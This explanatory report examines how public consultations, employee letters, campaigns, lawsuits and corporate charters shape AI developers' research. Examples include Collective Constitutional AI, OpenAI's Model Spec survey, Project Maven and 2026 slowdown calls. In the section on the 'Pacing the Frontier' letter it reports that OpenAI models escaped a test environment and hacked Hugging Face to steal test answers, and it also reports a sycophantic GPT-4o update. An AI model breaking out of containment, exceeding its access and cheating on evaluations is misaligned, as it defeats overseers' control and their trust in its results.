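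Pollsters have good reasons to avoid technical questions. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pew asks the general public about broad attitudes and would not use a term such as "algorithmic bias". Even then, around a fifth of people say they are not sure on some questions. Many more would probably be unsure if Pew asked whether developers should spend more on interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

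A 2018 survey by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closer to ranking research topics. It asked 2,000 American adults how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage 13 problems with AI. Data privacy, cyberattacks and surveillance ranked near the top. Each of these could be the subject of a research program, but respondents considered all 13 problems important, and the survey took place four years before ChatGPT came out.

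A better survey could briefly explain what each research topic might achieve, then give each person 100 points to divide among the topics. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes a similar technique, in which a team called Inclusive.AI let participants spread voting tokens across many statements, showing how strongly they felt about each one. The team asked about AI rules, but the same technique would work for research topics.

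### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, tried to write a chatbot's rules from the public's views. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge possible answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they produced a version based on public opinion.

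1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI.
2. Participants went to a website based on Polis, a tool for voting on short statements. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding new ones. Together they contributed 1,127.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they could not use in training, which left 275.
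4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by its support in both.
5. The researchers kept the top statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same.

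The score in the fourth step multiplies the two groups' support:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.72 and just missed the final cutoff of 0.723. A statement with unanimous support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller one scored 0.5, even though most participants agreed with it. The researchers set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

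*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers the experiment a step toward more democratic AI, but points out that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula gives a minority some protection if it is large enough for the software to treat as a group. With only two groups, a community of 2% of the population could unanimously oppose a principle and hardly lower its score.

About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and the two did about equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

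Anthropic later used at least one of the public's ideas in Claude 3, released in March 2024. It said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this experiment. Its later efforts to hear from the public have looked more like market research. In December 2025, for example, it published the results of interviews in which an AI model asked 1,250 professionals how they used AI at work.

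The experiment therefore changed a test model considerably and Claude slightly. It did not affect Anthropic's research priorities, because participants were asked for rules for a chatbot and had no useful way to request research on a topic such as malaria.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023, OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs grants, which paid teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding rules for AI. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams built prototypes such as video discussions and platforms for public audits of AI models. OpenAI did not commit to following any rules that the teams' participants wrote.

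Some of the teams' findings were encouraging. One team, Collective Dialogues, drew up guidelines for AI assistants on divisive subjects, including vaccines, and every guideline had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Other findings showed how hard it is to learn what the public wants. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day.

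Unstable opinions would be a bigger problem for a research agenda than for a chatbot's rules, because a developer can rewrite a rule about vaccine questions within weeks, but a research program may need years to produce results.

In January 2024 OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team to study how to collect public views and use them in training its models. This affected research by giving some researchers a new topic, but OpenAI chose that topic itself, without asking the public whether it was the best use of the researchers' time.

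OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a public consultation on the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI first ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In the fuller exercise that followed, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

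OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules.

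OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) shows that the company still makes the final decision on the Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final version. OpenAI says that public feedback from surveys, forms and published criticism has led to many changes.

Complaints can work faster than any of these methods. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode and notes that this problem was funny and alarming enough to spread on social media, but a subtler fault might never get the same attention from users. Dai,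 Raji and colleagues propose a permanent system that would collect individual reports and look for patterns, much as health agencies do with vaccine side effects. Such a system could also suggest research questions, because a pattern of similar failures often needs an explanation.

### What happens inside companies

Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023, before most of these projects began. The interviewees generally supported public participation, but most had little direct experience of it. The method they mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, usually experts.

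The interviewees described several obstacles. Participation took time and money, most staff had no training in it, and nobody was clearly responsible for it. One interviewee wanted to do more, but thought work on making language models truthful would take priority. Another remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

General-purpose AI made it harder to consult the public, because participants could not easily picture how people would use it. One company brought together members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw little use in it. A discussion of a developer's research agenda would probably have the same problem unless the organizers described specific projects.

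Groves and colleagues conclude that participation in the AI companies they studied was piecemeal, gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common participation was, but the researchers mostly chose people who were already interested in it, so it was probably rarer among other teams.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared advice with practice on a larger scale. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations, including the United Nations and the OECD, and found five reasons for involving the people whom an AI system affects:

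- giving them more power over decisions
- understanding the setting in which people will use the system
- anticipating risks
- building understanding and trust
- letting the public monitor the system

A survey of 130 people who worked on AI, and interviews with ten of them, found that companies involved outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with the law. These practices contributed little to the goals in the guidance. The respondents came from many industries, so the results describe ordinary AI development better than research at OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, both have a similar incentive to consult customers, who can say what they would pay for, rather than people who never use the product, who are expensive to consult and bring in no revenue.

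### How much power the public had

The Democracy Levels framework, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, compares AI decisions by how much power the decision-makers have handed to a democratic process. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes its levels as running from minimal consultation to substantive collective control.

The International Association for Public Participation has a more general scale with five steps along this range: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. An organization that consults the public promises to listen and to explain how the public's comments affected its decision, while one that empowers the public promises to do what the public decides. The table grades each example twice on this scale, because participants can have a lot of power within an exercise but very little over what happens afterward.

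| Example | Power within the exercise | Power over the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC poll | Choosing among fixed answers | None |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Collaborate: votes largely determined the test model's principles | Consult: Anthropic chose what to use in Claude |
| Democratic Inputs grants | Different for each team | Consult: OpenAI chose which ideas to develop |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Consult: participants ranked answers that OpenAI had prepared | Consult: internal reviewers accepted or rejected each change |

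On this scale, no developer has gone beyond consulting the public about its actual products.

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied consultations on AI policy in Australia (510 submissions), the United States (326) and Colombia (73). Individuals sent nearly three quarters of the American comments, while academics sent more than half of Colombia's. None of the governments advertised its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found that officials did not seem responsive to the comments. By comparison, nearly a thousand participants joined the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

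### Participation after the decision

Critics worry about "participation washing", in which public participation can make a decision look democratic after it has already been made. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan et al., 2025) cites earlier research that found most participation in AI projects takes place late, after developers have settled the system's basic design.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why this keeps happening even when officials mean well. Institutions record public input in forms they can process, such as attendance figures and summaries of comments. Suggestions for improving a system fit these records more easily than demands not to use it at all. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and looked for it in 22 documents about three American cases.

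- In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials made important choices about software that scores families for the risk of child abuse before they began to consult the community.
- In Detroit, officials carefully documented public participation over a police surveillance program, but it changed nothing.
- In Oakland, California, an ordinance gave the community a formal part in decisions about police surveillance technology. This worked better, but an exception for urgent circumstances left officials a way around the ordinance.

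Collective Constitutional AI had a similar filter. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because changing a constitution could not give the model that ability. They would probably also have removed a statement that Anthropic should stop building more capable models, since they could not have turned it into an instruction for choosing between two responses. Their technical reasons were sensible, but participants could affect only how the chatbot behaved, not whether Anthropic built it.

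Defenders of participation accept much of this criticism and want to give participants more power. Elmqvist and colleagues point to 1970s Scandinavia, where researchers worked with trade unions to influence how new machines changed people's jobs. They say workers resisted the changes less because they had some influence over them. A critic could see this as a warning, because a company benefits from less resistance whether or not its workers get what they want. Pandey and Saxena think participation worked in one of the Scandinavian projects because the unions had their own power and had secured a legal agreement.

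Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that any community could take part in training the largest models, which can cost more than a billion dollars. They would concentrate on systems that people build on top of those models, such as one for a school or a factory. They also describe a project in which people without formal training helped develop machine translation for more than 30 African languages. Those participants affected research directly because they were doing it themselves, outside the big developers.

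Bachmann and colleagues suggest involving the public much earlier. They argue that collective decisions are possible at every stage of development, starting with whether to build a system at all. Most people could not choose a model's architecture, but they may care about its energy use or how easily others can explain its behavior. Advocacy groups with technical staff could represent them in these decisions. Bachmann and colleagues offer mathematical criteria for judging such decisions but have not tested the approach in a company.

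A more modest defense is that nonbinding advice can still be useful if outsiders can check how the developer used it. A developer could publish its questions in advance, then publish every recommendation it received and explain any rejections. OpenAI met part of this standard in 2025. It released participants' answers and admitted rejecting some proposals, but it did not ask participants whether its final changes reflected what they had meant.

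### Patients who rank research questions

The James Lind Alliance, founded in 2004, gives the public a well-established way to help choose research questions in British medicine. It organizes "priority setting partnerships", in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition such as asthma or eczema.

1. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians decides what the partnership will cover.
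2. A public survey collects questions that people want research to answer.
3. Staff combine similar questions and check them against existing studies, removing those that already have a reliable answer.
4. Another survey reduces the rest to a short list.
5. Patients, carers and clinicians meet for a workshop and agree on a top ten.

Drug companies cannot take part in the ranking. On the participation scale, the alliance empowers patients and clinicians to write the list, but they can only advise the people who fund research.

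The results differ a great deal from what researchers choose to study on their own. In a 2015 paper, Sally Crowe, Iain Chalmers and colleagues compared registered clinical trials with the priorities of 14 partnerships. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied, but 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial ones. Patients and clinicians were more interested in treatments like physical therapy, psychological treatment and education. Companies can rarely patent these, which probably explains much of the gap.

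Some of the questions have led to large studies. A partnership on vitiligo, a condition in which skin loses its color, helped bring about a publicly funded trial of steroid ointment and handheld ultraviolet lamps with 517 patients. But a reliable figure for how many of the alliance's questions later received funding is hard to find, because a funder may support a study that matches a question without ever having seen the list. For a 2020 study, Kristina Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed people involved in past partnerships. They found that much depended on whether somebody turned the broad questions into workable studies after the workshop and persuaded funders to pay for them.

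A similar partnership for AI research could bring together people who use AI at work, people whose jobs it threatens, and researchers who know which questions are feasible. Checking whether a question had already been answered would be harder than in medicine, because developers keep many of their results private. The partnership would also need a funder, possibly the UK's Alignment Project. By backing that project, OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted the idea of helping to pay for research on questions that somebody else chose.

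## Campaigns, employees and lawsuits

A developer can ignore the public's advice with few consequences. Campaigners, employees and people who sue try to change that by threatening something the company needs.

| What they threaten | Who can threaten it | How the threat could reach research |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Campaigners, outside scientists, former employees | Executives drop a project that looks reckless, or pay for one that looks responsible |
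| Recruitment | Employees and people the company hopes to hire | Managers cannot staff a project, or give it up to keep their researchers |
| Revenue | Subscribers, businesses, government customers | The company can afford less computing power |
| Legal liability | Customers, nonprofits, state officials | A judge forbids some work, or the company's lawyers advise against it |

Consumers would have to cancel subscriptions in enormous numbers to affect research. If a million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, a developer would lose $240 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on computing every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

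Researchers have more direct leverage because they do the work. A developer that lost a tenth of its research labor but kept all its computing power would progress about 6% more slowly under the formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt (0.9^0.55 ≈ 0.94). The slowdown would be greater if the best researchers left. But the formula also counts AI agents as labor, so employees lose leverage as AI does more of the research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026.

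### Google employees and Project Maven

The best-known case of AI employees changing their company's plans began in early 2018, when Google staff learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

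In June Google said it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons, though it kept the right to do other military work. The employees had won most of what they asked for within about three months.

Several conditions helped the protesting employees. They objected to one contract, so they could easily check whether Google had dropped it. Google said the contract was worth about $9 million, less than 0.01% of its parent company's revenue the year before, although executives hoped for much more military business. Google was also competing for a small number of AI researchers who could easily find work elsewhere.

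The victory did not last. Other contractors took over the work on Maven, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. By then Google had also become more willing to confront protesters, dismissing about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

Employees tried again in 2026, when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies signed a letter urging their employers to keep similar limits. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon around the same time and said it contained such limits. Employees outside the negotiations could not check that claim as easily as Google's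 staff could check that a contract had ended.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of rival developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of the signers were anonymous. The number of signatures passed 1,200 the next day.

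The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down.

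They turned to the government because of the prisoner's dilemma. Even if two developers would both rather slow down together than race, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, because it pulls ahead of a slow rival and keeps up with a fast one. So both race unless somebody can verify that both have slowed.

Unlike the Google employees in 2018, the signers included many of the people in charge. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Just under half the early signers worked at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* estimates from LinkedIn figures that early signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter shows that worry about automated research reached the top of several companies, but it is weak evidence that ordinary employees can make executives do something they don't want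 to do.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools, but gave no date or budget. There is little sign that the government has begun the international effort. In November, President Trump was still encouraging companies to police themselves, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

OpenAI changed some of its research that July, but probably not because of the letter. A week before the letter appeared, the company disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of the two, an unreleased research prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. The incident also seems to have persuaded many people to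 sign the letter. In early June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, so its support for the letter was not a change of position.

Some outsiders thought the signers had asked for too little. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". Mowshowitz replied that a blunter text would have lost signatures. One signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, thought that democratic processes should set the pace of AI and that developers would first have to publish much more about their training runs and internal use of models.

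### The September calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the whole sequence took nine hours.

A few days before Amodei called for a slowdown, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The resignation may have affected when Amodei spoke, but Anthropic had wanted a coordinated way to slow down since June. Amodei also had commercial reasons to want rivals to slow down, since Anthropic was ahead in some respects.

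The executives had agreed that a slower pace would be wise, but they had not promised to cut training by a specific amount by a specific date. Amodei also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman said the companies did not need to wait for one.

Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. The pause, which came two weeks after Altman agreed that AI should slow down, was a real change to the company's research.

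But there were at least two other possible causes, the escape itself and a lawsuit about ChatGPT's safety that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had filed in June. Three months later the state requested a court order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models unless outsiders oversaw the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. Facing that request, OpenAI had a good reason to show the judge that no order was necessary. The escape is probably the best explanation for the pause, because OpenAI needed to fix the problem anyway. The lawsuit may have made the company more willing to announce the pause and to say what would end it.

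### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the executives' exchange, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country with a paid subscription to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that subscribers get less for their money if the main rivals in AI agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would make them. The plaintiffs allege that most of the coordination took place in public on September 12 but that it began to take shape months earlier, according to Eastman (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*.

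American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the government has applied it to research before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled and promised not to make such agreements.

Good intentions are a limited defense in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would design unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. AI developers who argued that racing was unsafe would have to explain how their argument differs.

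The subscribers still need evidence that the developers agreed to slow down, because each developer may lawfully decide to do so on its own, even after hearing that its rivals will too. Four executives who praise the same idea on the same day might have an agreement or only similar opinions. The subscribers would also have to show that development slowed and that their subscriptions lost value as a result. If they proved all this, antitrust law would entitle them to three times their losses.

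The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such an objection would have little legal basis, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961.

The suit therefore creates a problem for campaigners. The prisoner's dilemma gives each developer a reason not to slow down alone, so campaigners ask all of them to slow down together, as several state legislators did in a letter in September. But a joint promise in response could expose the companies to a claim like the subscribers', and a letter from state legislators cannot exempt anyone from federal antitrust law. A developer that does not want to slow down can also use the legal risk as an excuse. It is safer for campaigners to demand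 a law, or a change that each company can make without consulting the others.

### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declared that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award in computer science, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

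According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organizers also complained that Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The policy sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause training or deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The February version dropped the commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued, in essence, that stopping alone would not help if less careful rivals kept going.

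Almost nothing but reputation enforced this promise about research. Anthropic (2023) calls the policy "a voluntary framework" on its website. The company could change it without anyone's permission, and it issued at least four more versions between February and July.

The signers asked readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" rather than asking the company to restore the commitments, and no change in research would clearly satisfy that request. They published the statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when its reputation with investors mattered most. The company still raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The statement may have put off some buyers or job applicants, but any effect is hard to see.

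Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei announced the pause in an essay that continued his argument from September, so the company's earlier plans explain it at least as well as the criticism does. The pause applied only to releases, so Anthropic can still train stronger models and use them in its own research. As of December 2, the July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy was still current.

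Campaigns that target a company's reputation work best on companies that market themselves as responsible. Other companies may learn to promise less, because nobody can accuse a developer of dropping a commitment it never made. An earlier campaign avoided this problem by applying the same demand to everyone. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it would be safe. The call had over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, but developers kept working toward more capable AI.

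### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Two months earlier, one of those nonprofits, the Alliance for Secure AI, had wanted something more measured than the Sanders superintelligence bill.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws by showing that a business practice breaks them. According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs list five practices that they consider unlawful:

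- letting AI recursively improve itself
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying advanced AI that poses catastrophic risks
- deploying AI that hacks other people's computers
- deploying AI that can escape its developer's control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river.

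Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also quotes Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

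The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable models. They also want to bar AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into such models, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). This second ban would directly control how developers do research. At Anthropic, AI-driven research took about 12% of research computing in one week of July, though some of that work may have had enough human direction to remain legal under the ban.

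The plaintiffs face several obstacles.

To have standing, private plaintiffs have had to show since 2004 that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023 California's Supreme Court ruled that an organization can meet this test if it spends staff time responding to a practice that threatens its mission, though time spent on the lawsuit does not count. The nonprofits have a reasonable chance of meeting the test, but they need evidence of resources they actually spent.

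Hacking is already a crime, so the plaintiffs can cite existing law when they object to AI that breaks into other people's computers, though the companies may reply that they did not intend it. No statute clearly forbids developing superintelligence, so the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that it is unfair, or a nuisance, before the harm they fear has happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers were doubtful about suits of this kind.

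To issue and enforce the order, a judge would have to define "more capable" clearly enough for engineers to obey, then supervise five companies' research for years. California courts can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would make them do the work of a regulator. The companies could also argue that the legislature considered the subject in 2025 and chose disclosure rules. That choice might persuade a judge to leave the matter to legislators, although it would not make dangerous research legal.

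As of November 13, no court had ruled on the claims. Even a failed suit could affect research if a judge first lets the plaintiffs demand internal documents, because the public would learn what executives knew about particular experiments. But if courts treat executives' warnings as admissions, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them.

### AIDS activists and drug trials

AIDS activists in the United States probably ran the most successful public campaign to change research. By 1987 AIDS had killed tens of thousands of Americans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved one drug for it, AZT, which cost about $10,000 a year. That March, activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power.

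In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. About a week later the agency announced quicker procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases. The protest can't be the whole explanation, because the FDA had been preparing the rules for months at the request of Vice President George Bush, who led a campaign to reduce regulation. Drug companies also wanted faster approval.

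The activists' influence is clearer in a proposal called the "parallel track". Patients who did not meet a trial's entry rules normally could not get the drug. ACT UP's Jim Eigo and others proposed giving it to them outside the trial while the trial continued. Anthony Fauci, who ran most federal AIDS research, endorsed the idea in June 1989. That autumn the drug ddI became available this way, and it eventually reached more than 20,000 people.

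AIDS activists also wanted to influence which studies the government paid for. In May 1990 about a thousand of them protested at the National Institutes of Health, demanding more research on the infections that killed people with AIDS and more women and people of color in trials. That year activists gained seats on the committees that planned federally funded AIDS trials.

In a 1995 paper, the sociologist Steven Epstein describes four ways in which people without scientific training made researchers take them seriously.

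- They learned the science. Iris Long, a retired chemist, taught ACT UP members about drugs and trials, and some of them came to know the literature better than many doctors.
- They could speak for the patients whom researchers needed to recruit.
- They joined ethical arguments to scientific ones. They pointed out, for example, that people would cheat in a trial they considered unfair, which would spoil its results.
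- They took sides in existing disputes among experts. Some statisticians already wanted trials with looser entry rules, because the results would apply to more patients.

Activists had power because researchers could not get good data without patients' cooperation. Patients in early trials had their pills chemically tested to see whether they were placebos, and some shared their drugs with other participants.

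The campaign also had risks. In 1993 a large European trial found that people who started AZT before they had symptoms lived no longer than people who waited. Some activists came to think they had pushed for speed at the expense of evidence. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA to require a larger trial of a new drug before approving it.

AI campaigners lack several of these advantages. Federal agencies paid for much of the AIDS research and approved the drugs, so AIDS activists could address their demands to public officials. AI developers pay for their own research and do not need volunteers who can refuse to take part. Users supply some training data and feedback, but enough of them probably would not withhold it together. AIDS activists also agreed on a goal, whereas people who want to influence AI disagree about whether to stop it, slow it or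 use it for different things.

The lesson about expertise applies better to AI. The activists Epstein studied could tell a statistician what was wrong with a trial and suggest a better one. A group that could do the same for an AI developer's safety tests would be harder to dismiss than one that only asked for more safety.

### Industry's influence and civil society's resources

Developers also try to influence the public bodies and experts who might restrain them. For a 2024 study, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how they do this in the United States. The experts were mainly worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss, and 13 described advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research,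 and nine mentioned their control over information that officials need. Seventeen interviews can't establish how often these methods succeed.

A draft bill from Anthropic shows how a developer's expertise can help it set the agenda. In October 2026 someone leaked the draft, which the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had wanted to see what the company's ideas would look like as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that such a draft becomes the starting point for negotiations, so its weaknesses matter even if the company would accept something stronger. Congressional offices with their own technical staff would have less need to ask a developer for a draft.

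Companies sometimes pressure their critics. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project, during its legal fight with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that OpenAI demanded his private messages about California's SB 53 while the legislature was considering the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Answering a subpoena can take time and money that a group with a handful of employees needs for its campaigns.

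AI companies have far more resources than nonprofits. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, close to the budget of the UK's Alignment Project. Nonprofits can still win with much less money, as Encode and its allies did with SB 53, but they usually have to focus on one or two bills and leave the rest to the companies' lobbyists.

Civil society also has trouble finding people who understand developers' research. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies pay more and have the computing power that many experiments need. Universities and nonprofits therefore have fewer people who could propose an alternative to a developer's research program, and some of them depend on grants or computing credits from the developers.

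Wei, Ezell and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government and civil society. Such funding is scarce because many people rich enough to support work on AI made their money in technology. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. Financial ties to a developer do not always prevent criticism of it. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose chair and president both signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

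## Charters, attorneys general and shareholders

Nonprofits that sue AI developers have to persuade a judge that an existing law covers their complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic have given a few people a more direct claim by writing a public purpose into their legal documents. A company's legal form determines who has this claim, and ordinary members of the public rarely do.

### Who can enforce a public purpose

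A charity has no owners and must use its assets for a purpose that benefits the public. A public benefit corporation has shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. In a trust, trustees hold property for other people or for a stated purpose. Anthropic's trust holds a special share that lets it elect directors.

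| Legal form | Example | Who can go to court over its public purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | The OpenAI Foundation | Mainly state attorneys general |
| Public benefit corporation | Anthropic, and OpenAI's business | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Trust that elects directors | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company, and groups of large long-term shareholders |

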